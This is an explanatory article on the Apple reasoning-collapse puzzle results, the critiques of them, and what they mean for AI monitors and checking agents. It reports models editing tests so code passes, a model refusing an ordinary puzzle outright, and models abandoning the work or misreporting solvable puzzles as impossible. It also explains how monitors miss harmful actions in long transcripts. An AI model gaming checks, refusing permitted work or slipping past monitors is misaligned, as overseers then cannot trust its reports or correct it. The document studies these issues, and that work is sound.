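# What reasoning-collapse findings imply for trusting AI models with long oversight tasks

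## Reasoning models, scalable puzzles and the two oversight jobs

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, often at length, before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that several of these models solved small logic puzzles but failed completely on larger versions. AI companies also use language models to supervise other models. Whether a model that fails on larger puzzles can be trusted to supervise growing amounts of work depends partly on why the models failed, which researchers have argued about since, and partly on how much supervision has in common with solving a puzzle.

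Most of this supervision concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. Inside the companies that build AI, the main check on agents at work is now another AI model, often one of the company's own, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "oversight" more broadly, to cover auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Here, a long-horizon oversight task means supervising work that runs over many steps, either by reading its record or by acting as an agent that checks it.

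### Thinking tokens and output limits

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output. A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in that it produces thinking tokens before starting its answer. These tokens are its working, and can include trial solutions, checks and fresh starts. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to right ones. Working helps because later tokens can build on earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to produce a whole solution at once.

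Every model has an output limit, the most text it can produce in one response, and both its thinking tokens and its answer count towards it. Shojaee and colleagues allowed their main models 64,000 tokens. Limits have risen since, though not enormously. OpenAI's specification page for its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an output limit of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic set the same figure for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The context window is a separate and much larger limit that covers all the text a model can work from at once. For GPT-6 Astra it is 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, about seven times as much as the model can write in one response. The output limit constrains a puzzle solution but not a record that the model only has to read.

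Systems also do not always keep thinking tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives an example of a multi-step conversation in which the system carries forward the inputs and visible outputs from each step but discards the thinking tokens. In such a system, if the model works out a result at step 5 but never writes it in its visible output, that result is gone by step 50.

### Four puzzles that grow

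The Apple team chose puzzles because a puzzle can grow while its rules stay the same. The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. At the start all the disks sit on the left peg with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to rebuild the stack on the right peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 for the smallest to 3 for the largest, the shortest solution takes seven moves. Shojaee and colleagues included it in their instructions to the models as a worked example:

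1. Disk 1 from left to right
2. Disk 2 from left to middle
3. Disk 1 from right to middle
4. Disk 3 from left to right
5. Disk 1 from middle to left
6. Disk 2 from middle to right
7. Disk 1 from left to right

Disk 3 cannot move until disks 1 and 2 are out of its way on the middle peg, which takes three moves, and putting them back on top of it takes three more. The same method works for any number of disks N: move the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(N) is the fewest moves for N disks, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A person making one move a second, nonstop, would finish 10 disks in about 17 minutes and 20 disks in about 12 days.

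Solutions to Checker Jumping grow more slowly in length. N red checkers and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and must swap sides. A checker may slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it may not move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

| N | Tower of Hanoi, N disks | Checker Jumping, N checkers of each colour |
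|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 15 moves |
| 5 | 31 moves | 35 moves |
| 8 | 255 moves | 80 moves |
| 10 | 1,023 moves | 120 moves |
| 20 | 1,048,575 moves | 440 moves |

In River Crossing, N actors and their N talent agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Three pairs in a two-person boat need 11 crossings. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack each time. In both puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

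A computer program replayed each of the models' answers move by move. An answer did not have to be the shortest one, but a single illegal move made it fail. A model can therefore have high step accuracy, the share of single steps it gets right, and still solve hardly any large puzzles, because small chances of a slip add up over hundreds of moves. "Collapse" means that accuracy falls to zero or near zero once a task passes some size. A gradual decline of a few percentage points with each added disk is easier for an overseer to handle because it gives some warning.

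### Four meanings of "complexity"

People discussing these results tend to say that models fail as "complexity" rises, a word that covers at least four things that do not rise together.

One is the number of steps, which is what the table shows. Shojaee and colleagues call it compositional depth.

The puzzles also differ in the number of choices at each step. A Tower of Hanoi position never offers more than three legal moves, however many disks there are, because disk 1 can go to either of the other two pegs and at most one move is possible between those two pegs. In River Crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat, there are 21 ways to fill the boat for the first trip (six people alone, or 15 combinations of two), and the rule about agents excludes 12 of them.

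The amount of state a solver must remember is another separate quantity. State is whatever the solver has to track to make the next move correctly. For the Tower of Hanoi, it is the peg on which each disk sits, so ten disks need ten entries, and adding a disk roughly doubles the moves but adds only one entry. Blocks World needs more state for its size because the order of the blocks within each stack matters too. The models in the Apple tests had no board to look at. They produced a list of moves, so at move 500 a model had to work out the current position from the moves it had already written, or use tokens to write the position out as it went.

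Finally, a model may fail at a puzzle because it is rare in the training data. A puzzle that appears with its solution on thousands of web pages may be easier for a model than one that hardly appears at all. One model solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this was because larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not know what the training data contained.

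These four properties can grow at very different rates. Going from 8 to 10 disks in the Tower of Hanoi quadruples the number of steps, but it adds only two entries to the state and leaves the choices at each step unchanged. Anyone applying a puzzle result to another kind of work therefore has to check which of the four properties that work shares.

### Planning and execution

Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, while execution means carrying out steps already decided. The Tower of Hanoi requires little planning but a great deal of execution, because the procedure above (move the smaller disks aside, move the largest across, then put the smaller disks back on top) is a complete plan for any number of disks. River Crossing requires more planning and less execution. Its 11 crossings are quick to write down, but the solver has to find them, and five of them must bring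 somebody back to the starting bank.

Planning and execution overlap somewhat. Someone following the Hanoi procedure still has to remember which smaller stack they are moving and where, and a solver that loses its place has arguably failed partly at both. Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate the two by including a written procedure in the instructions, which did not help the models. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that cannot plan may do well with a checklist from a person, but if the problem is execution, it makes more sense to split the work into shorter pieces or give the repetitive part to an ordinary program.

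### Reading the record

A monitor is a model that reads an agent's transcript and flags harmful or mistaken actions. The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also includes the original instruction and the model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. People usually come in at the end. In the setup that GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes, human reviewers decide whether what the monitor flagged is a real concern.

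Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, mention experiments in which models given a software task altered a test so that the existing code would pass, instead of making the code work. A monitor has to catch that kind of edit. It stands out in a transcript of 20 steps, but the same edit is easy to miss in one of 2,000, where the agent may have edited dozens of other tests for good reasons.

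The work can also get harder without the transcript getting longer. Almost anyone can see that the altered test no longer checks anything if the program adds up a shopping bill, but if it is an encryption library, telling a fair correction from a cheat may take an expert, even when the transcript is only ten steps long. The monitor's answer is short in both cases, a flag or no flag and perhaps a sentence of explanation.

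Two numbers describe how well a monitor does this. The miss rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain one harmful action each. If it catches eight of the ten and also flags 50 of the 990 harmless transcripts, its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is about 5%. Human reviewers then have 58 transcripts to read, 50 of which are harmless. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that flags every transcript has a miss rate of zero.

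### Carrying out the check

In the other job, the overseer works as an agent itself. Suppose an agent has spent several days rewriting a company's payment software, and the company asks a second agent whether any of the changes exposes customers' card numbers. The second agent lists the changed files, opens them, follows each changed function into the other files that use it, runs tests, notes what it has covered and writes a verdict. This might take a few hundred steps for 50 changed files and tens of thousands for 5,000. More files also mean more state to remember, because the agent needs an accurate list of what it has already checked. It has to plan as well, since nobody has told it which files to open first or when to stop. An early mistake can last. If the agent opens an old version of a file and marks it as safe, it may never return to that file. However, it can rerun a test or reopen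 a file, whereas the puzzle-solving models could not go back after submitting an illegal move.

Companies combine the two arrangements. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system, which include a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, then further automated investigation and a human response.

Horizon length and time horizon both measure how long a task an agent can complete, and they are easy to confuse. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ten-disk Hanoi takes over a thousand steps but only a quarter of an hour of human time, whereas a tricky security review might take 60 steps and occupy an expert all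 day.

The checking agent's job resembles solving one of the puzzles, while the monitor's is more like reviewing a finished list of 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves for illegal ones. The monitor doesn't have to find a plan or choose moves, but it still has to track the position through the whole list, because whether disk 4 may go on the middle peg at move 700 depends on every earlier move. Shojaee and colleagues' program did this job with four simple tests on each move. Software work and office work rarely come with a program like that. The team gave this as one of the limitations of their study, since it may not be possible to check every step so precisely in less structured fields.

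## The view that reasoning models have a real limit

Shojaee and colleagues concluded from their puzzle experiments that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that extra thinking only delays the failure. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the results as support for what he had argued about neural networks since 1998. He thought they also supported Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had criticized reasoning models on similar grounds for some years.

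The team later revised the paper, dropping the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles after criticism of the test items. The paper tested models from early 2025, which are now several generations old.

### How the team ran the tests

Researchers had mostly measured reasoning models on mathematics problems. Shojaee and colleagues had reason to distrust those scores, because models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while human entrants did better. The human results suggest that the 2025 problems were no harder, so one explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

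The team compared models in pairs to isolate the effect of thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, shares its underlying model with the ordinary V3. The team also ran a smaller model derived from R1, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. OpenAI does not show o3-mini's thinking text, so the team could count its thinking tokens but not read them.

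Each model produced 25 answers for each puzzle at each size. The team discarded answers in the wrong format and ran the rest through the simulator, its move-checking program. With only 25 answers, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 11%, although zeros at several sizes in a row are much less likely to be due to chance. The team told the models to write out the full list of moves whenever they tried a solution while thinking, so the simulator could test abandoned attempts as well as final answers.

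### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones.

Thinking uses tokens, so the team also compared the pairs at equal token budgets. Each version got as many attempts as the budget allowed, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. This nearly closed the gap between the versions on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. It did not on medium-sized puzzles, which is evidence that thinking does something there that repeated guessing cannot. Both versions still failed on the largest puzzles at every budget the team tried.

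The size at which accuracy reached zero varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but Marcus pointed out that it solved fewer than 80% of puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. R1 solved 18.2% with eight disks and failed at nine. In Checker Jumping, models collapsed at around four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and in River Crossing they mostly collapsed at three pairs.

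### Thinking tokens that fall as puzzles grow

The models' thinking tokens rose roughly in step with puzzle size at first, but began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most runs ended well short of the output limit. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues called this a decline in "reasoning effort" and treated it as a sign of a built-in limit, since the models had more room to work and did not use it. Critics have questioned how much room the longest Hanoi answers left. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), who also believe the models have a real limit, argue in *Position* that the length of a model's thinking does not measure effort at all.

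Their evidence comes from a model they trained on intricate mazes, together with the search records of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. They then tested it on open grids with no walls, which take A* almost no work to solve. The model failed on these grids, often after writing extremely long reasoning, and in many cases it reached its length limit. The length of its reasoning had seemed to track difficulty on mazes like those in its training data, but this connection broke down on unfamiliar ones.

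If the same holds for the models in the Apple tests, their thinking tokens may have fallen just because large puzzles look unlike anything in their training, and the fall would not show reduced effort. That would still fit the general view, but it would weaken the argument from unused tokens, because there would no longer be any reason to think a longer run would have gone better.

### Supplying the algorithm

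The experiment that most impressed sympathetic readers gave the model a method, so it didn't have to find one. For the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues added to the prompt a short program, written in near-English, that set out the standard method for any number of disks. They also reminded the model to keep track of the top disk on each peg. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

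Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the paper, told Marcus that the result showed more than a failure to solve a puzzle, because the model only had to follow the steps. He said that, from what the team had seen of the models' working, "their process is not logical and intelligent", though he did not claim that people have no limits.

The team got a similar result on Checker Jumping, but the procedure it supplied there tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Following that procedure means searching, which could take far more steps than the solution itself. The Hanoi version tests pure execution better because every step in its procedure is a step of the answer. However, the models may well have already learned the Hanoi method, in which case the prompt added nothing new.

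Even so, the result helps locate any limit. Models that lacked a plan should have done better when given one, and models that already had one failed in carrying it out. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the evidence points to execution, so "cannot reason" is a loose description of a model that may know the method but lose track of where it is in the steps.

### Where the first wrong move came

The simulator also recorded where each answer first broke a rule. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100, but with 12 it failed before move 50.

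The standard solution to the 12-disk puzzle starts by moving the ten smallest disks to the right-hand peg, which is exactly the ten-disk puzzle, so the first 1,023 moves are the same in both. A model that makes over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12 has therefore failed at a point where both puzzles require the same moves. If it had a fixed chance of error at each move, its first error would tend to come at about the same place in both. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have changed how the model handled the early moves.

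Some of the difference could be noise. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that models "sometimes" fail earlier on larger puzzles, and the point of first failure varied more in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. Reasoning models got further on average before their first error, but on puzzles too large for either to solve, the non-reasoning models occasionally lasted longer, which suggests that more thinking doesn't always make execution more reliable.

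Performance differed even more between puzzles. Claude produced about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. The number of possible move sequences cannot explain this gap, because a 255-move Hanoi solution has vastly more of them than an 11-move River Crossing solution. The team suspected that the gap came from the training data, so it warned against ranking the puzzles by difficulty and preferred to compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

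### What the models wrote on the way to an answer

The team then looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abandoned attempts. They extracted each distinct list of moves from the thinking text, ran it through the simulator, and recorded how far into the text it appeared.

On easy puzzles, Claude often reached a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With one to four disks, later attempts were less likely to be correct than early ones. With five to seven disks, accuracy instead rose slightly as the thinking went on. With eight or more, almost no attempt at any stage was correct, and Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and did not recover in the rest of its thinking.

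In one of two transcripts the team printed, for example, Claude was given a two-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes three moves. It wrote the correct solution almost at once, then repeated it six times, partly because it kept returning to a supposed ambiguity in the wording of the goal.

The other transcript, on River Crossing with two actors and their two agents, is more relevant to oversight. The puzzle takes five crossings, and the prompt included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the format. Claude rejected three legal positions as violations of the rule about agents and correctly rejected one illegal position. It then wrote a solution that left an actor with the wrong agent after the third crossing, checked it, and declared it correct. The solution began with the same two crossings that Claude had earlier rejected as illegal.

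This single transcript was chosen because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such mistakes happen. But the task was short, with only four people and five crossings, and the model made its mistakes when checking a stated rule against a position it had just written down.

### From four puzzles to a general limit

Taken together, the findings support an argument that goes roughly like this:

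1. The rules of each puzzle stay the same at every size, so a model that had learned a general method on small versions could apply it to larger ones.
2. On larger versions, the accuracy of every reasoning model tested fell to zero or close to it.
3. The models did not run out of room, because most runs ended well below the output limit.
4. They did not fail for lack of a method, because supplying one made no difference.
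5. The number of steps does not explain the failures either, because a model could make 100 correct moves in one puzzle and four in another.
6. The models have therefore learned something narrower than a general method, tied to the examples in their training data, and a large enough version of a task will defeat them.

The well-known steep fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is relatively weak evidence of a real limit. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move would produce a steep fall. River Crossing and Checker Jumping are better evidence because models failed on them after very few moves.

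Shojaee and colleagues were cautious about the last and largest step in the argument, writing that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Tests of a handful of models on four puzzles cannot by themselves establish that such barriers exist, and sympathetic commentators have tried to supply the rest of the argument.

Marcus argues that neural networks generalise well within the range of examples they were trained on and tend to break down outside it. He reported failures of this kind in the much simpler networks of the 1990s, and regards the puzzle results as the same weakness in a far larger system. His theory explains the River Crossing result well, but nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contains. This makes it much easier to declare a task outside the range after a model has failed on it than to say so beforehand.

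Kambhampati and colleagues offer experimental evidence that thinking tokens can improve answers without being a record of any procedure. They trained models to solve mazes, pairing some examples with search records from other mazes, which had nothing to do with the answer. Models trained entirely on these mismatched records found paths about as well as models trained on correct ones. Accuracy dipped only when the two kinds were mixed. In further tests, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths without necessarily making the models' search records more valid. The researchers accept that such text can be meaningful, but argue that nothing in the training requires it to be.

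If that is also true of large commercial models, one should not expect a model that solves a puzzle with five disks to solve it with ten, because it may not have been following a procedure at all. The experiments tested purpose-trained models on mazes and some fine-tuned open models on question answering. They show that thinking tokens can be useful even when they are meaningless, but not how often this happens in leading reasoning models.

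Failing to execute a method is also different from not having one. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and few would conclude that those people don't understand the puzzle. He answers that we build computers to be more reliable than people at this sort of work. That is a fair standard for a machine, but it changes the claim from whether models reason to whether they are reliable. Oversight depends on reliability, because a reviewer who understands the rules but loses track halfway through is not much use.

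*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar thresholds in some newer models and describes the limit as a "finite effective capacity for maintaining structured state". Their claim is more modest than Marcus's and more useful, because they name the capacity that runs out.

### A mathematical version

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, try to derive a limit from first principles. They treat a chain of reasoning as a system that moves from one state to the next, with a little random noise entering at each step. An error already present grows by a factor ρ per step, and each step adds fresh noise with variance σ². Starting from no error, the total variance after N steps is

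σ² (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2(N − 1))) = σ² (ρ^(2N) − 1) / (ρ² − 1).

Suppose the reasoning stops making sense once this total passes some tolerance Ψ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the longest useful chain:

N* ≈ ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ).

In an invented example where errors grow by 5% per step, the noise variance is 1 and the tolerance is 1,000, the limit is about 48 steps. Halving the noise variance raises the limit only to about 55 steps, while halving the growth rate to 2.5% raises it to about 80. On this account, reducing the noise in each step helps less than keeping earlier errors from growing.

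The predicted limit depends on ρ being greater than 1. If a model corrects its errors faster than it amplifies them, ρ is below 1, the total levels off, and there need not be a limit. Li and colleagues say that ρ is typically above 1 for complex tasks, but they assumed this and did not measure it. They measured the accuracy of seven models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-mini, on a set of hard mathematics problems called Omni-MATH. Accuracy rose at first as the models explored more lines of reasoning or longer ones, and then fell. The theory predicts this pattern, but other explanations would too.

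Their proposed remedy also narrows the claim. When a chain of reasoning shows signs of instability, their system condenses it into a short summary, discards the rest and restarts from the summary. They report that this extends the range of tasks a model can handle. Since restarting can postpone the limit, the limit applies to a single unbroken chain and not necessarily to every system built from the same model.

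### What the authors concede

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent real-world or knowledge-dependent problems. Their method also needs tasks in which a program can check each step exactly. They could use most of the commercial models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine the models' internals. That makes the word "fundamental" hard to justify, because the experiments show that models fail but not what in their construction makes them fail.

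### What the view would mean for agents

Marcus, a supporter of this view, wrote in an earlier post, *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, that nobody could build reliable agents "on this foundation". He was responding to a different Apple study, in which adding irrelevant details to a mathematics problem changed the models' answers. Writing later about the puzzles, he added that alignment and safety would be hard to achieve without reliability, and that he would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that cannot do arithmetic.

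Marcus's most practical point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* is that success on small cases gives an illusion of mastery. He called it "ominous" that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with six disks and collapse by eight. Because nobody can tell in advance which size will be too large, people have to test everything.

Kambhampati takes a less sweeping view, telling Marcus that the failure to learn an algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer", since an approximation is good enough for some purposes. For agents, Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish thinking tokens from tool calls. A tool call commits the agent to an action in the outside world that it may not be able to undo, so they favour controlling tool calls over trying to interpret the thinking tokens that precede them.

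Applying this to an agent that checks other agents' work requires only a small inference, because such an agent also has to follow a procedure over many steps and keep track of what it has covered. If the view is right, a company that tested the agent on projects of 50 files would learn little about how it performs on projects of 5,000. A more detailed procedure might not help either, since the models did no better when the team gave them the algorithm. The main reason for caution about this inference is that a checking agent, unlike the models in the puzzles, can test its work as it goes.

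### What it would mean for monitors

Proponents of this view have said less about monitoring. The clearest statement comes from Kambhampati and colleagues, who think it unwise to rely on thinking tokens for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence that those tokens correspond to what the model computes. They recommend having a third party verify the model's solutions or decisions directly. They also describe a study in which people saw a model's answers but could not check them independently. Participants who saw the model's thinking, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

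This criticism applies only to evidence from an agent's written reasoning, so it does not affect a monitor that reads only the agent's actions. A monitor that reads both could give the actions more weight. Verification, the recommended alternative, is easiest where a program can do the checking, but companies use model-based monitors largely for work where no such program exists.

Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor Marcus tested whether a monitor would itself collapse on long transcripts. Their findings are weaker evidence of collapse for monitors than for agents. A monitor writes a short verdict, so a limit on producing long sequences of correct moves need not affect it, but a limit on tracking state would, since a monitor also has to track state. The River Crossing transcript suggests that a model can also misapply a plain rule to a short record, both by missing violations and by finding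 ones that aren't there.

If monitors have such a threshold, it would be harder to notice than a failed puzzle. The simulator rejects an answer that contains an illegal move, but a monitor that can no longer follow a transcript may raise no flag, which is also what happens when the agent behaves well. To detect the problem, a company would have to plant known harmful actions in transcripts as long as the ones it monitors. It would also have reason to use different model families for the agent and the monitor. If failure depends on what was rare in the training data, a monitor from the agent's own family would be worst at judging the work the agent is most likely to get wrong.

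## The view that the tests were at fault

Critics answered Shojaee and colleagues within days. Most accepted that the models had failed but disputed what the failures meant. They argued that some puzzles needed answers too long for a model to write, others had no solution, and the rules of the test excluded the method a programmer would use. If the critics are right, the puzzle results give little reason to distrust a model with a long oversight task, but they do give a reason to test models carefully.

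The most widely shared reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), set out the main objections in a few pages. Lawsen meant it as a joke, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, reproduces a post in which Lawsen recalls a researcher telling him that his "obvious satire" looked much like the submissions that conference reviewers regularly see. The Decoder reported that the comment was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it "an error-ridden joke" and held that the Apple result still looked basically correct. The reply could still contain a sound argument, and the Apple team later dropped the puzzles that one of its objections concerned.

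### Room for the answer

Lawsen counted about ten tokens for each Tower of Hanoi move, because the models had to write a move as three numbers with brackets and commas. A solution for N disks then takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens, plus a little for the surrounding text. Setting this equal to an output limit L and solving for N gives

N ≈ log₂(L / 10),

which is about 12.6 when the limit is 64,000 tokens. Lawsen gives the answer as 12 to 13 disks, but since disks come whole, the largest list that fits is the one for 12.

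| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The first version of the Apple paper went up to 20 disks, which would take over ten million tokens to solve. No model could have passed the largest tests, however well it reasoned. Today's larger limits would barely help, since doubling the limit to 128,000 tokens allows only one more disk.

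Even a 12-disk solution may not fit within the token limit, because the instructions asked for the complete list of moves in both the thinking and the answer. At ten tokens a move, two lists take 81,900 tokens. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimated only eight tokens a move, but two lists would still take 65,520, just over the limit. In practice, the models usually ignored the instruction to list the moves while thinking about large puzzles, and only this left room for the answer.

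None of this explains a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes up 4% of the limit. The models failed several disks below the ceiling of around 13, although Khan and colleagues, three researchers at Pfizer, wrote that this ceiling corresponded to the sizes at which the models failed.

Lawsen's first version seemed to close that gap. He assumed that a model had to write out the whole list so far at every step, which would cost ten tokens for the first move, 20 for the second, and so on. A solution of M moves would then cost

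10(1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1)

tokens, or 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. That put the ceiling very near the size at which accuracy began to fall. In the abstract of that version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, he wrote that the tests "systematically exceed" the output limits at the reported failure points.

Readers pointed out that models do not repeat the list at every move. The text also gave five tokens a move, while the formulas used ten. Lawsen corrected both errors, moved the old calculation to an appendix and softened the abstract to claim only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits.

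### Stopping early

After correcting the arithmetic, Lawsen still had to explain the early collapse. He argued that the models "choose" to stop, either because they misjudge how much room they have or because a full list seems too long to be worth writing. His evidence was a replication by a Twitter user, @scaling01, in which a model stopped partway through a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long".

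Other people who reran the puzzles saw similar behaviour. Lawrence Chan, who worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes his attempt in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced an incorrect list of moves in the requested format without working them out. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, often refused the ten-disk puzzle outright.

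Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave the ten-disk puzzle to DeepSeek's R1. Early in its thinking, the model wrote that generating all the moves manually was "impossible", and it spent the rest looking for a shortcut. Goedecke concludes that somewhere past eight or nine disks the test starts measuring a different skill, because the model stops working through a known procedure and tries to invent a way to avoid the work.

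This would also explain why thinking tokens fell as the puzzles grew, which the Apple team took as a sign of a built-in limit. Chan suggests that the habit comes from training, where models mostly solve mathematics problems or write code, and carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is rarely a good way to do either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes a similar argument from Kevin Bryan, who compares the models to a person who has five minutes for a problem that needs an hour and so gives an approximate answer. Bryan thinks developers train models to do the same.

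Shojaee and colleagues reply that the mistakes come too early to be explained mainly by truncation. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came near move 40 of 255. A model that had simply stopped writing would have left a correct but unfinished list.

They are weaker evidence against what Chan saw. A model that stops working through the puzzle but still writes a list of moves will probably make early mistakes, so the position of the first error doesn't show whether it lost its place or never tried. Finding out requires reading the thinking text, and Chan suspects that the team did not read enough of it. However, his observation starts at nine disks and Goedecke's example has ten, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed almost every time at eight. Goedecke found that R1 also called smaller puzzles tedious, but then went through the moves.

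The Apple team also tested whether random sampling was causing the long answers to fail. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. R1 still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at temperature zero, at eight disks instead of nine. The team concludes that sampling was not the primary cause, which is reasonable for that puzzle.

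Their Blocks World figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that removing the randomness left the collapse at roughly the same point in every puzzle. At temperature zero, R1 failed with only four blocks, but with ordinary sampling it solved 44.1% of puzzles at that size and did not collapse until 30 blocks. The experiment also cannot show that the models were trying. A model that gives up on long problems may do so at any temperature, and the most likely token, which temperature zero selects, can still be wrong.

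The team also removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. This excludes the sizes at which the output limit alone guaranteed failure, but the collapse at seven to nine disks remains.

### Puzzles with no solution

River Crossing had a simpler problem, which is that some of its puzzles had no solution. The mathematics is not in dispute. The Apple team used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles and kept adding pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A two-person boat can therefore take up to three pairs across, and a three-person boat up to five. Every puzzle with six or more pairs and a three-person boat was impossible, and the models scored zero for failing to solve it.

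The condition follows from the rule about agents. When there are agents on both banks, each bank can hold only complete pairs, because an actor separated from their own agent would be with another actor's agent.

If the boat holds three, at most three agents can go when agents first cross, so at most three pairs are then on the far bank. Somebody has to bring the boat back. Apart from undoing the last crossing, the only load that leaves complete pairs on both banks is one pair, so two pairs remain across. If five pairs started, the three agents on the near bank can now all cross at once, leaving only actors to fetch. If six pairs started, four agents are waiting, one too many for the boat. Taking one pair over and bringing another back leaves the same number of pairs on each bank. A boat for four avoids this problem because it can take two pairs over and bring one back, and it can repeat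 this for any number of pairs.

Lawsen wrote that the scoring penalised models for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution. He gives no examples of a model doing so, and results from Khan and colleagues give reason for doubt. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, on River Crossing puzzles, including the solvable one with five pairs and a boat for three. The model solved only trivial cases, and several times it confidently declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". If a model said the same about a puzzle that really is impossible, that would be weak evidence that it had recognised the puzzle had no solution.

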